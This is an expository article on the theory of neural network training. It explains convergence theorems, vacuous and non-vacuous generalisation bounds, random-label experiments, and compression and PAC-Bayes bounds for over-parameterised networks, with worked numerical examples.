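# Judging theoretical guarantees about neural network training: non-vacuousness, consistency with experiment, and over-parameterisation

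## What do theorems about training promise, and what are they tested for?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A network that classifies pictures passes the pixel values through a series of layers and outputs a score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a simple non-linear operation. A large network has too many weights to set by hand, so people find them by training the network on examples labelled with the right answers.

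The usual method is gradient descent. It starts from random weights and tries to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. It uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a short way in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. The length of each step depends on the learning rate, or step size, which the user picks. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

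A trained network's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it can be expected to get wrong among new examples from the same source. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for estimating the test error. The theory assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution, an assumption that Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call crucial in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. It can be very large, since a function that only stores the training pictures and their labels has a training error of zero but can do no better than guess on other pictures.

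### Two kinds of guarantee

Training can go wrong in two ways. Gradient descent may fail to bring the loss down, because a neural network's loss is not a simple bowl and a method that only moves downhill could get stuck well above the lowest point. Or the training loss may fall to zero and the network may still do badly on new data. Convergence theorems address the first problem and generalisation bounds the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the two as separate questions with separate mathematics.

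*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves a well-known convergence theorem. It concerns a network with one hidden layer of h units, trained on n examples with a squared-error loss, in which gradient descent changes only the weights leading into the hidden layer. If no two training inputs are parallel, the step size η is small enough and h is large enough, then with high probability over the random starting weights, the loss after k steps is at most (1 − ηλ/2)^k times its starting value, where λ is a positive number that depends on the training inputs. The loss therefore shrinks exponentially towards zero. The required width is of the order of n⁶, with further factors that depend on λ and on the allowed failure probability. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the n⁶ term alone by 64. The proof works because no weight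 moves far from its starting value in so wide a network, a regime that neural tangent kernel theory describes in the limit of infinite width.

The theorem's only condition on the labels is that they are bounded, so it holds equally for pictures with correct labels and for pictures with random labels, where there is nothing to learn. It concerns only the training loss. Theorists are still proving results of this kind, for instance in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026).

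A generalisation bound usually has this form:

test error ≤ training error + penalty, with probability at least 1 − δ

We can measure the training error directly. The penalty grows with some measure of how freely the network could fit the examples, such as its number of parameters P, the size of its weights, or the number of bits needed to describe it. It normally shrinks as n grows, often in proportion to 1/√n. The failure probability δ allows for an unlucky draw of the data. With δ = 0.05, if we repeatedly collected a fresh training set and retrained the network, the inequality would fail in at most one case in twenty. (In the theorem of Du and colleagues, the probability is over the starting weights, with the data fixed.) A bound holds whether or not training went well, so a network with a training error of 40 per cent can have a small bound on the gap between its training and test errors.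 Guaranteeing a low test error requires both a low training error and a small penalty.

### The simplest bound, and why it needs fresh data

Take a finished network and 10,000 examples that played no part in its training. Score each example 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. These scores are independent of one another, and the expected value of each is exactly the test error, so their average should land close to it. Hoeffding's inequality gives the distance. For m independent quantities between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses its expected value by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

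t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3.69 and t is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A network that gets 5 per cent of the held-out examples wrong has a test error between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Halving the error bar takes four times as many examples. The formula does not include the network's size, so a network with ten weights and one with ten billion get the same error bar. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that people who report classification results should routinely use a test-set bound.

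Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), gives three possible purposes for a more complicated bound than this: to explain why a network generalises, to predict how well it will do, and to find ideas for better training methods. Held-out data serve well for prediction, but they use up labelled examples that could have gone into training. They don't explain why the network generalises, because good performance on unseen data is what needs explaining. Nagarajan suggests that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had, which means the training examples, though the thesis later questions this rule.

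The same formula does not apply to the n training examples, because they were used to choose the function. Suppose we label each of ten pictures "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. There are 1,024 ways to label ten pictures, so take 1,024 functions, one for each way. Exactly one of these functions gets all ten labels right, and a procedure that minimises training error will return it. Its training error is zero, but its test error is 50 per cent on new coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality is still correct for each of the 1,024 functions taken alone, since any particular function had only one chance in 1,024 of matching the coins.

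According to Nagarajan, the mistake arises because each function has its own unlucky data sets, on which its measured error is misleading. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that drawing one of a given function's unlucky data sets is improbable, but it doesn't identify them, and they differ from function to function. Training produces a function to suit the data, so the data may well be unlucky for that particular function, as they always are in the coin example.

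### A bound for a network chosen on the same data

The remedy is an inequality that holds for all the candidate functions at once, on the same draw of the data, so that it also holds for whichever one training produces. This type of guarantee is called uniform convergence. The simplest useful one is the countable-hypothesis bound, where a "hypothesis" is a candidate function and "countable" means that the candidates can be put in a list, which may be infinite. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that networks on a computer are countable because a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits.

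Before seeing any data, give every candidate f a weight P(f), zero or positive, so that all the weights add up to at most 1. (P(f), with its bracket, has nothing to do with P, the number of parameters.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, every candidate f with a positive weight satisfies

test error of f ≤ training error of f + √( (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / (2n) )

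*PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails* (2019) attributes a theorem of this form to David McAllester, and *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* calls it the Occam's Razor Bound.

The proof uses the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. For a fixed candidate f, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ·P(f) and solving for t gives the square root above, so each candidate has a chance of at most δ·P(f) of breaking its own limit. The chance that at least one candidate does so is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most δ because the weights sum to at most 1. All the limits therefore hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, including the limit for the network that training picked out.

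The penalty for choosing among many functions is often modest. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 1.2 points for a single function fixed in advance and 2.9 points for a choice among a million equally weighted candidates. In the coin example, with 1,024 candidates and ten pictures, it is 70 points. The resulting bound is vacuous because it is worse than the 50 per cent error of guessing. Any bound below 50 per cent would have been false in this example.

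The weights must not depend on the training data. Otherwise one could train the network first, give it a weight of 1, and claim the error bar of a function fixed in advance. Any weights that meet this condition are allowed. Wilson stresses that they need not reflect the truth or the functions that training tends to produce; a poor choice makes the bound loose but leaves it valid. The penalty depends on the trained network's weight and the number of training examples, however many other candidates are on the list. For a network with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 50,000 training examples, the penalty is about 8 percentage points.

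### Over-parameterisation and the three tests

This theory has difficulty with the networks that interest practitioners. A network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than training examples (P > n). Du and colleagues mention an image classifier with about 100 times as many parameters as examples. Over-parameterised networks can usually fit any labels. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to a standard set of training images and found that ordinary networks still reached a training error near zero, with a test error no better than chance. The same networks generalised well when trained on the true labels. Over-parameterisation is common but not universal. Wilson notes that many large language models are not over-parameterised, because they train on so much text.

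A bound meant to explain this behaviour must do more than be true. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) listed five requirements for such a bound, which three tests cover. The first is non-vacuousness, or whether the guaranteed number gives any information. The second is consistency, or whether the guarantee changes as the behaviour of real networks changes. The third is over-parameterisation, or how to judge a guarantee that depends on the size of the network.

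| What a bound should do | Test |
|---|---|
| Be small, ideally below 100 per cent error | Non-vacuousness |
| Apply to the network that SGD produced, without modification or explicit regularisation (added devices to keep it simple) | Non-vacuousness |
| Rise with the share of training labels that someone has randomly flipped | Consistency |
| Fall as n grows, at the same rate as the real gap | Consistency |
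| Depend on width and depth as the real gap does | Over-parameterisation |

Small bounds are hard to obtain. For a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, trained to tell 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs apart, *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) reports that an older bound based on the sizes of the weights comes to 12,557, for an error that cannot exceed 1. Such norm-based bounds are still often vacuous for practical deep networks, according to *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The same test should also require that the bound apply to the unmodified network, because a small bound for some other network is of little use. Several of the bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter reviewed held only for a compressed or randomised version of the network that SGD had produced.

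A bound can be absurdly large and still be consistent with experiment. The label criterion follows from Zhang's experiment, in which the gap was small with true labels and large with random ones. A penalty that is equal in both cases cannot explain the difference. The new bound meets this criterion in the cat-and-dog experiment, where its main term rose with the real gap as the researchers corrupted more of the labels. Nagarajan and Kolter added the criterion about the training set size, n, after finding that some norm-based bounds grew with it. In his thesis, Nagarajan treats failing this criterion as more fundamental than failing to follow small variations in other settings, but concedes that any such ranking is partly subjective.

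How a guarantee depends on width and depth is also a matter of consistency with experiment. It is worth testing separately because wider networks often have smaller generalisation gaps, where parameter counting would suggest larger ones, and because a theorem may hold only for network sizes that nobody uses.

Nagarajan and Kolter judged in 2019 that no known bound met all five criteria, and proved that in certain settings every uniform-convergence bound is nearly vacuous. Others have since made progress on individual criteria. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) addresses both non-vacuousness requirements, and Wilson cites recent bounds that get tighter as the number of parameters rises.

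Nagarajan and Kolter wrote their list for generalisation bounds, but the three tests carry over to convergence theorems with some adjustment. A convergence theorem gives no information about a training run that does not meet its conditions on width and step size. It is consistent if real training speeds up and slows down as the theorem predicts. Du and colleagues checked for this kind of consistency on 1,000 artificial data points with random labels, using networks of several widths. The weights stayed closer to their starting values in the wider networks, as the proof requires. The wider networks also trained faster, although the rate in the theorem does not depend on width. Du and colleagues attributed this to λ's counterpart in the actual network being larger at greater widths.

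## When is a bound vacuous, and why do classical bounds fail for large networks?

A bound on a classifier's test error is vacuous if it is 100 per cent or more, because every classifier satisfies such a bound. The same theorem can give a vacuous bound for one network and training set and an informative bound for another.

### Where the line falls

The simplest threshold for calling a bound vacuous is 100 per cent error. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used it in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) still compares its results with "the trivial bound of one".

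Many researchers use a stricter threshold, the error of random guessing. Picking one of k equally common categories at random gives the wrong answer with probability 1 − 1/k. That is 50 per cent for two categories, 90 per cent for CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, and 99.9 per cent for ImageNet, which has 1,000. A bound of 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 rules out error rates above 95 per cent, but random guessing would still do better than the guarantee.

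When there are many categories, random guessing is nearly always wrong, so a bound can be non-vacuous and still be far from tight. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) gives an upper bound of 96.5 per cent on the error of an ImageNet network, but the network got only about 40 per cent of held-out pictures wrong.

Language models need a different threshold. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Researchers usually score it by its loss in bits, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss has no maximum, because that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. The usual threshold is log₂ V bits, the loss of a model that gives equal probability to all V tokens in the vocabulary. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a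 vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this is 15.62 bits.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reports a bound of 70.76 bits for an ordinary GPT-2 model whose measured loss on held-out text was 4.35 bits. For a drastically compressed version, the bound was 12.12 bits and the measured loss 10.53. The compressed model has the better guarantee, but it often produces ungrammatical text. For models trained on text with the order of the tokens shuffled, the bound in bits was still non-vacuous, but the bound on the share of wrong next-token predictions became vacuous. Whether a bound is vacuous can therefore depend on the choice of score.

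Whether a bound is vacuous can also depend on the amount of data. For GPT-2, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration samples, which is below the 15.62-bit threshold for vacuousness, and 20.11 bits with 32,000, which is above it.

### A million parameters and 60,000 examples

The countable-hypothesis bound shows how badly parameter counting fails. Take a network with one million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, and 60,000 training examples, the size of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. It takes 32 million bits to write down all the parameters, so there are at most 2^32,000,000 such networks. If we treat them all alike, each one gets the weight P(f) = 2^−32,000,000, and

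ln 1/P(f) = 32,000,000 × ln 2 ≈ 22.2 million

penalty ≈ √( 22.2 million / (2 × 60,000) ) ≈ 13.6

The failure-probability term adds only 3 to the 22.2 million when δ = 0.05. The theorem therefore guarantees that the test error is at most 1,360 percentage points above the training error.

The bound is still vacuous with a single bit per parameter, because the penalty is 240 points. With 32 bits, getting the penalty below 100 points would take more than 11 million examples or a network with fewer than about 5,400 parameters.

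The equal weights cause the problem because they give a network that training might produce the same penalty as one whose parameters are random digits. The non-vacuous bounds for large networks depend on weighting the candidate networks unequally.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

Many parameter settings give the same answers on the data, so counting networks also overstates the variety of answers. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures that variety instead. A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The 1,024 functions in the coin example shatter their ten pictures. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

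Consider the functions on the number line that output "yes" to the right of some cut-off and "no" to the left. They shatter any single point, because we can put the cut-off on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points, because no cut-off gives "yes" on the left point and "no" on the right one. The class therefore has VC dimension 1, although it contains infinitely many functions. For a class with VC dimension d, the penalty is roughly √(d·log n / n), which is small only if n is much larger than d.

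Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, bounded the largest possible VC dimension d of ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For P parameters and L layers, it lies between constant multiples of P·L·log(P/L) and P·L·log P. At fixed depth it grows slightly faster than the number of parameters, and a deeper network can have a larger VC dimension than a shallow one with equally many parameters.

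Dziugaite and Roy applied this theory to MNIST, using 55,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each. A first layer of only 72 units already has 56,448 weights, and because the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters, the bound is vacuous. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and the best known upper limits on their VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million. Even the lowest limit gives √(26 million / 55,000) ≈ 22, or 2,200 percentage points, before the logarithmic factor. The networks misclassified less than 2 per cent of the test pictures on a two-category version of the task.

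The VC dimension ignores which inputs the training set contains. Rademacher complexity takes them into account. Toss a coin for each of the n training inputs to get a value σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose outputs, also +1 or −1, agree best with the tosses. The complexity is the agreement that this best function achieves, averaged over all possible tosses:

R = average over σ of the maximum over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

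A class with one function has R = 0, and a class that can match every sequence of tosses has R = 1. The penalty is R, or 2R in Wilson's version, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. If R is close to 1, the bound is vacuous. We can estimate R for a real network by training it on random labels and measuring how well it fits them.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random category and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation. All four networks reached zero training error on the true labels.

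| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

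Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached a training error of 4.8 per cent on more than a million random labels, without new tuning. Its test error was 99.9 per cent, the same as guessing, compared with 40.2 per cent when the same network was trained on the true labels.

The group then altered the CIFAR-10 pictures by shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way, shuffling each picture's pixels differently, or replacing the pictures with random noise. The networks could still fit the training set, and they began to fit noise pictures sooner than they did real pictures with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise pictures differ more from one another than photographs from a single category do, which makes it easier to fit arbitrary labels to them.

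In a further experiment they randomised only some of the labels. Training error stayed at zero, and test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the share of random labels increased. The generalisation gap therefore varied while the network, the training method and n stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary for a small gap between training and test error nor sufficient by itself. They tested weight decay, which discourages large weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the pictures. Weight decay and random cropping together lowered the small Inception network's test error from 14.3 to 11.0 per cent, and all three methods together lowered the ImageNet network's from 40.2 to 22.2 per cent. But the networks without regularisation still did far better than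 guessing, and regularisation usually failed to prevent networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network fitted random labels with a training error of 8.8 per cent, but weight decay did stop the small AlexNet from fitting them.

They also proved that a fairly small network, with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights, can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, with the weights chosen so that all n numbers differ, and sorts the inputs by that number. Each of the n hidden units outputs zero below its own threshold and rises linearly above it. One threshold goes just below the smallest number and one goes in each gap between neighbours, so the first input activates only the first unit, the second activates the first two, and so on. We can then set the output weights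 in order, using each one to get the corresponding label right without changing the outputs for earlier inputs.

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so 103,072 weights suffice, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that ordinary training finds weights that fit random labels in the networks people use.

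### What the experiment rules out

Suppose a theorem bounds test error by training error plus a penalty for any data distribution, and the penalty depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm, n and δ. The penalty is then the same for true and random labels. On random labels, the small Inception network has zero training error and 90 per cent test error, so the penalty must be at least 90 percentage points for the theorem to hold. The bound on true labels is therefore also at least 90 per cent, although the network's actual test error there is 14.3 per cent. This applies to any valid penalty of this kind, so a better proof cannot avoid it.

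This argument rules out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability. Rademacher complexity depends on the pictures but not on their labels. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example could change the loss on any example, in the worst case over all data sets, so it is the same for true and random labels.

The argument need not apply to a penalty that depends on the labels or the trained weights, or to a theorem that makes an assumption about the data that excludes random labels. But such a penalty is not necessarily useful. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model to MNIST and found that a preprocessing step halved its test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, while the size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390. A penalty based only on the size of those weights would have risen as the model improved.

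### Did generalisation need rethinking?

Zhang and colleagues argued that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which such large networks count as simple, and they still held this view in a 2021 version of their paper. A commentary published with that version in Communications of the ACM, *Why Don’t Today’s Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, agreed that there was still no conclusive explanation.

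The 2021 version argues that a measure of generalisation cannot be good if it comes out the same on natural and randomised data. Wilson replies that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds pass this test, because their penalties depend on the solution that training reached. He concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation.

If a network reproduces 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels, anyone with the images can recover the labels by running it. Random labels cannot be compressed, so describing the network must take at least 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits on average. That gives a penalty of about 107 percentage points in the countable-hypothesis bound, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be, however we choose the weights P(f). A network trained on true labels may have a much shorter description, because true labels follow patterns.

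Experiments support this. Dziugaite and Roy trained a network with 600 hidden units to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Their PAC-Bayes bound on test error was 16.1 per cent with true labels and 135 per cent with random ones. Zhou and colleagues trained several versions of a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, each with a different share of random labels, and then removed weights. They could remove half the weights from every version with almost no loss of training accuracy. Beyond that, the versions with more random labels lost accuracy faster.

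Wilson adds that models other than neural networks also behave this way. A polynomial of degree 150, with a stronger penalty on its higher powers, fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly.

Both sides agree that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail for large networks. Wilson is right that theorems able to pass the random-label test already existed. But Dziugaite and Roy seem to have been the first to get an error bound below 100 per cent from one of these theorems for a network with more parameters than examples. They did so in 2017, and wrote that the experiments of Zhang and colleagues had prompted their work. The test is also weak, since a penalty only has to be larger for random labels than for true ones to pass it.

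Wilson's point corrects a common overstatement. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) states that any uniform bound over a set of networks fixed in advance must be vacuous in deep learning, because the set contains networks that memorise noise. That reasoning applies when every network in the set has the same penalty. The countable-hypothesis bound also holds uniformly over a fixed set, but it gives each network its own penalty.

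### Vacuous and false bounds

The 1,360-point guarantee is correct, and no experiment could refute it. A bound is false if the test error exceeds it more often than δ allows, for instance because someone chose the weights P(f) after seeing the training data. A false bound of 5 per cent could mislead people into trusting a bad network, while a bound of 1,360 per cent gives them no reason to trust or distrust the network. Zhao likewise notes that a uniform-convergence bound can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data exactly.

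Researchers disagree about whether a vacuous bound can help to explain anything. Dziugaite and Roy argue that an explanation of generalisation logically requires a non-vacuous bound. They wrote that norm-based bounds were widely accepted as explaining generalisation at least "qualitatively", but the state-of-the-art bounds of this type that they evaluated on networks trained by SGD were vacuous. If a theorem shows only that a network with small weights has an error below some figure above 100 per cent, it gives no information about that error. They added that a better theorem might still derive a useful bound from the small weights.

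Zhou and colleagues describe a more modest purpose for such bounds, which is to give qualitative evidence that some property of networks matters for generalisation. They say held-out data can estimate the error itself. A vacuous bound may provide this evidence if its penalty rises and falls with the real error. The support then comes from the match with experiment, because the theorem would be true even if the property were irrelevant.

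A vacuous bound can also show how much a proof must improve. In the million-parameter example, the description of the network must shrink from 32 million bits to about 173,000 before the penalty drops below 100 points. For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues compressed a network to an effective size of 350 KiB and estimated that about 30 KiB would give a sharp bound for a network with 90 per cent training accuracy and 70 per cent test accuracy. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) later reduced the size to 46.3 KB, but the bound fell only from 96.5 to 94.1 per cent.

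## How can a network with more parameters than data get a non-vacuous bound?

In the countable-hypothesis bound, even a network with a million parameters has a small penalty if it was assigned a large weight before anyone saw the data. There are two main ways to keep the penalty small. One is to assign larger weights to networks with shorter descriptions, then compress the trained network. The other is to bound the average error over a region of similar networks, because describing a region takes fewer bits than describing one network inside it.

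### Counting the bits

The compression route has four steps:

1. Choose a file format for networks before seeing the data.
2. Train a network by any method, then shrink it, for example by deleting weights and rounding the rest.
3. Measure the training error of the shrunken network and count the bits in its file.
4. Put both numbers into the bound.

A file of b bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᵇ, so ln 1/P(f) is b × ln 2. The weights of the 2ᵇ files of exactly b bits add up to 1, so the total has to be divided among the different lengths. Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing it equally among all lengths up to 2⁷² bits, which adds 72 bits to the count. Wilson uses a scheme that adds about 2 log₂ b bits. Either addition is negligible for a file of many thousands of bits.

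With 60,000 examples, the earlier limit of about 173,000 bits keeps the penalty below 100 percentage points. The penalty grows with the square root of the number of bits, so halving it means cutting the bits to a quarter. A penalty of 10 points allows only about 1,700 bits, which is enough for 54 weights at 32 bits each, and a penalty of one point allows about 13 bits.

Zhou and colleagues applied the recipe to LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits. They deleted all but 1.5 per cent of the weights, which left about 6,500. They then replaced each remaining weight with one of 16 shared values, which four bits can identify, and compressed the list of the weights' positions. The resulting file was 8.1 KiB, about 66,000 bits. Allowing for the network's tolerance of noise reduced this to about 51,000 bits, for which the square-root formula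 gives a penalty of 54 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues used a sharper inequality to get a better limit of 46 per cent error.

For ImageNet they chose MobileNet, a network designed to run on phones. Deleting two thirds of its parameters and rounding the others cut it from 5.93 MiB to 452 KiB. The allowance for noise reduced this to 350 KiB, which gave the 96.5 per cent bound mentioned earlier. The bound is 89 per cent if a prediction counts as correct when the true category is among the network's five best guesses. They could not get non-vacuous bounds for AlexNet and VGG-16, older networks with 61 and 128 million parameters.

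*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) made the files smaller by restricting training. Training can change the weights only by adding a fixed random matrix times a short list of numbers. A random seed chosen in advance determines the initial weights and the matrix, so the file needs to contain only the short list, which the method also rounds and compresses. According to figures collected in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this lowered the MNIST bound for LeNet-5 to 11.6 per cent, while the network's test error was about 1 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the bound for a convolutional network was 58.2 per cent.

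### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised classifier, which draws a network at random from some distribution for each prediction. We fix a prior distribution π before seeing the data and choose a posterior distribution ρ afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but ρ can be any distribution, not only the one that Bayes' rule gives. The training and test errors of ρ are the averages of those errors over networks drawn from it.

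The theorem charges for the distance between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(ρ‖π) = average of ln( ρ(f) / π(f) ) over networks f drawn from ρ

The divergence of ρ from π is zero if they are identical, and it grows as ρ concentrates on networks that π made improbable. Suppose π spreads its probability evenly over a million networks. If ρ puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. If ρ spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 of them, the divergence halves to ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

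For any prior fixed before the data, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples, every posterior ρ satisfies

kl( training error of ρ ‖ test error of ρ ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Here kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. To get a bound, we look for the largest test error that satisfies the inequality. A simpler but looser version resembles the countable-hypothesis bound:

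test error of ρ ≤ training error of ρ + √( ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) )

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) attributes this version to David McAllester, with a later improvement by Andreas Maurer. If ρ puts all its probability on one network f, the divergence is ln(1/π(f)), and the bound is the same as the countable-hypothesis bound except for the small logarithmic term.

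The proof shows why we may choose ρ after seeing the data. For each network f, let D(f) be n times the kl between its training and test errors. For a network fixed in advance, a large D is rare, and Maurer showed that the average of exp(D) over possible data sets is at most 2√n. This bound still holds if we also average over networks drawn from π, because π does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, the average of exp(D) under π exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ.

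By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the average of D under any ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(D) under π. We have already bounded that last average, and the bound does not depend on ρ, so the result holds for all posteriors at once. Because kl is convex, the kl between the average errors is at most the average kl. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

### Why tolerance to noise saves bits

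Dziugaite and Roy used normal distributions for both π and ρ. Their prior centres each weight on its random starting value w₀ with variance λ, and their posterior centres it on a trained value w with its own variance s. The divergence is then a sum with one term for each weight:

½ × ( (w − w₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s) )

The term with (w − w₀)² measures how far the weight has moved, and the other terms measure how precisely it must be specified. A weight that has stayed at its starting value adds 5.9 bits to the KL divergence if it tolerates noise with a standard deviation of only 1 per cent of the prior's, 2.6 bits if it tolerates 10 per cent, and less than half a bit at 50 per cent. A weight that can take any value the prior is likely to produce adds nothing. In a very large network, changing any single weight often has almost no effect on the predictions, so the total KL divergence can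 be far smaller than the number of parameters suggests.

John Langford and Rich Caruana had used this idea in 2002 for networks with two hidden units. They tested how far they could move each weight separately before the training error rose. Dziugaite and Roy point out that this test fails in large networks, where moving one weight rarely matters but moving thousands together does. They instead trained a network in the usual way and then ran gradient descent on the bound for 200,000 steps, adjusting every w and s, together with λ. To keep the bound valid, they restricted λ to a list of values fixed in advance and added a small term to the bound to account for choosing from the list.

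They used the two-category MNIST task described earlier, with 55,000 training digits. All errors in this table are for the randomised network, and the divergence is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL divergence | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
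| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | 135.2% |

We can check the second row by hand. The right-hand side of the theorem is about 5,150/55,000, or 0.094. With a training error of 2.8 per cent, the largest test error that keeps kl within 0.094 is 16.1 per cent. The square-root version would have given 24.5 per cent, so the kl version is much tighter when the training error is small. The divergence of 5,144 nats is about one bit for every 63 parameters.

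The largest network has more than seven times as many parameters as the smallest, but its divergence is only about 50 per cent larger. On the same architecture, the divergence is 39 times as large for random labels as for true ones, because the network needs precise weights to store random labels. Even with this larger divergence, minimising the bound raised the training error on random labels to 11 per cent.

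These bounds apply to the noisy network, whose error was 3.4 per cent in the second row. The theorem doesn't directly bound the error of the ordinary network Dziugaite and Roy started from, which had a test error of 1.8 per cent. They found that the original weights stayed close to the centre of the final distribution, which makes a large difference in behaviour between the two networks unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

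Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the remaining weights of their compressed networks. This cut the size counted in the bound by 1.88 of 8.1 KiB for LeNet-5 and by 102 of 452 KiB for MobileNet. Wilson explains that if any network from a region will do, the choice of which one to send can carry a separate message, so those bits don't count toward the network's size.

Part of the remaining looseness arises because the bound depends on the weights, and many different weights compute the same function. Take a network with a single hidden ReLU unit, with weight w₁ on its input and w₂ on its output. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. With a prior centred on zero with variance 1, the distance term in the divergence is 1 nat for the first pair and about 50 nats for the second. Each hidden unit in any ReLU network can be rescaled in this way, and *Non-Vacuous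 Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the divergence can differ by any amount between networks that compute the same function.

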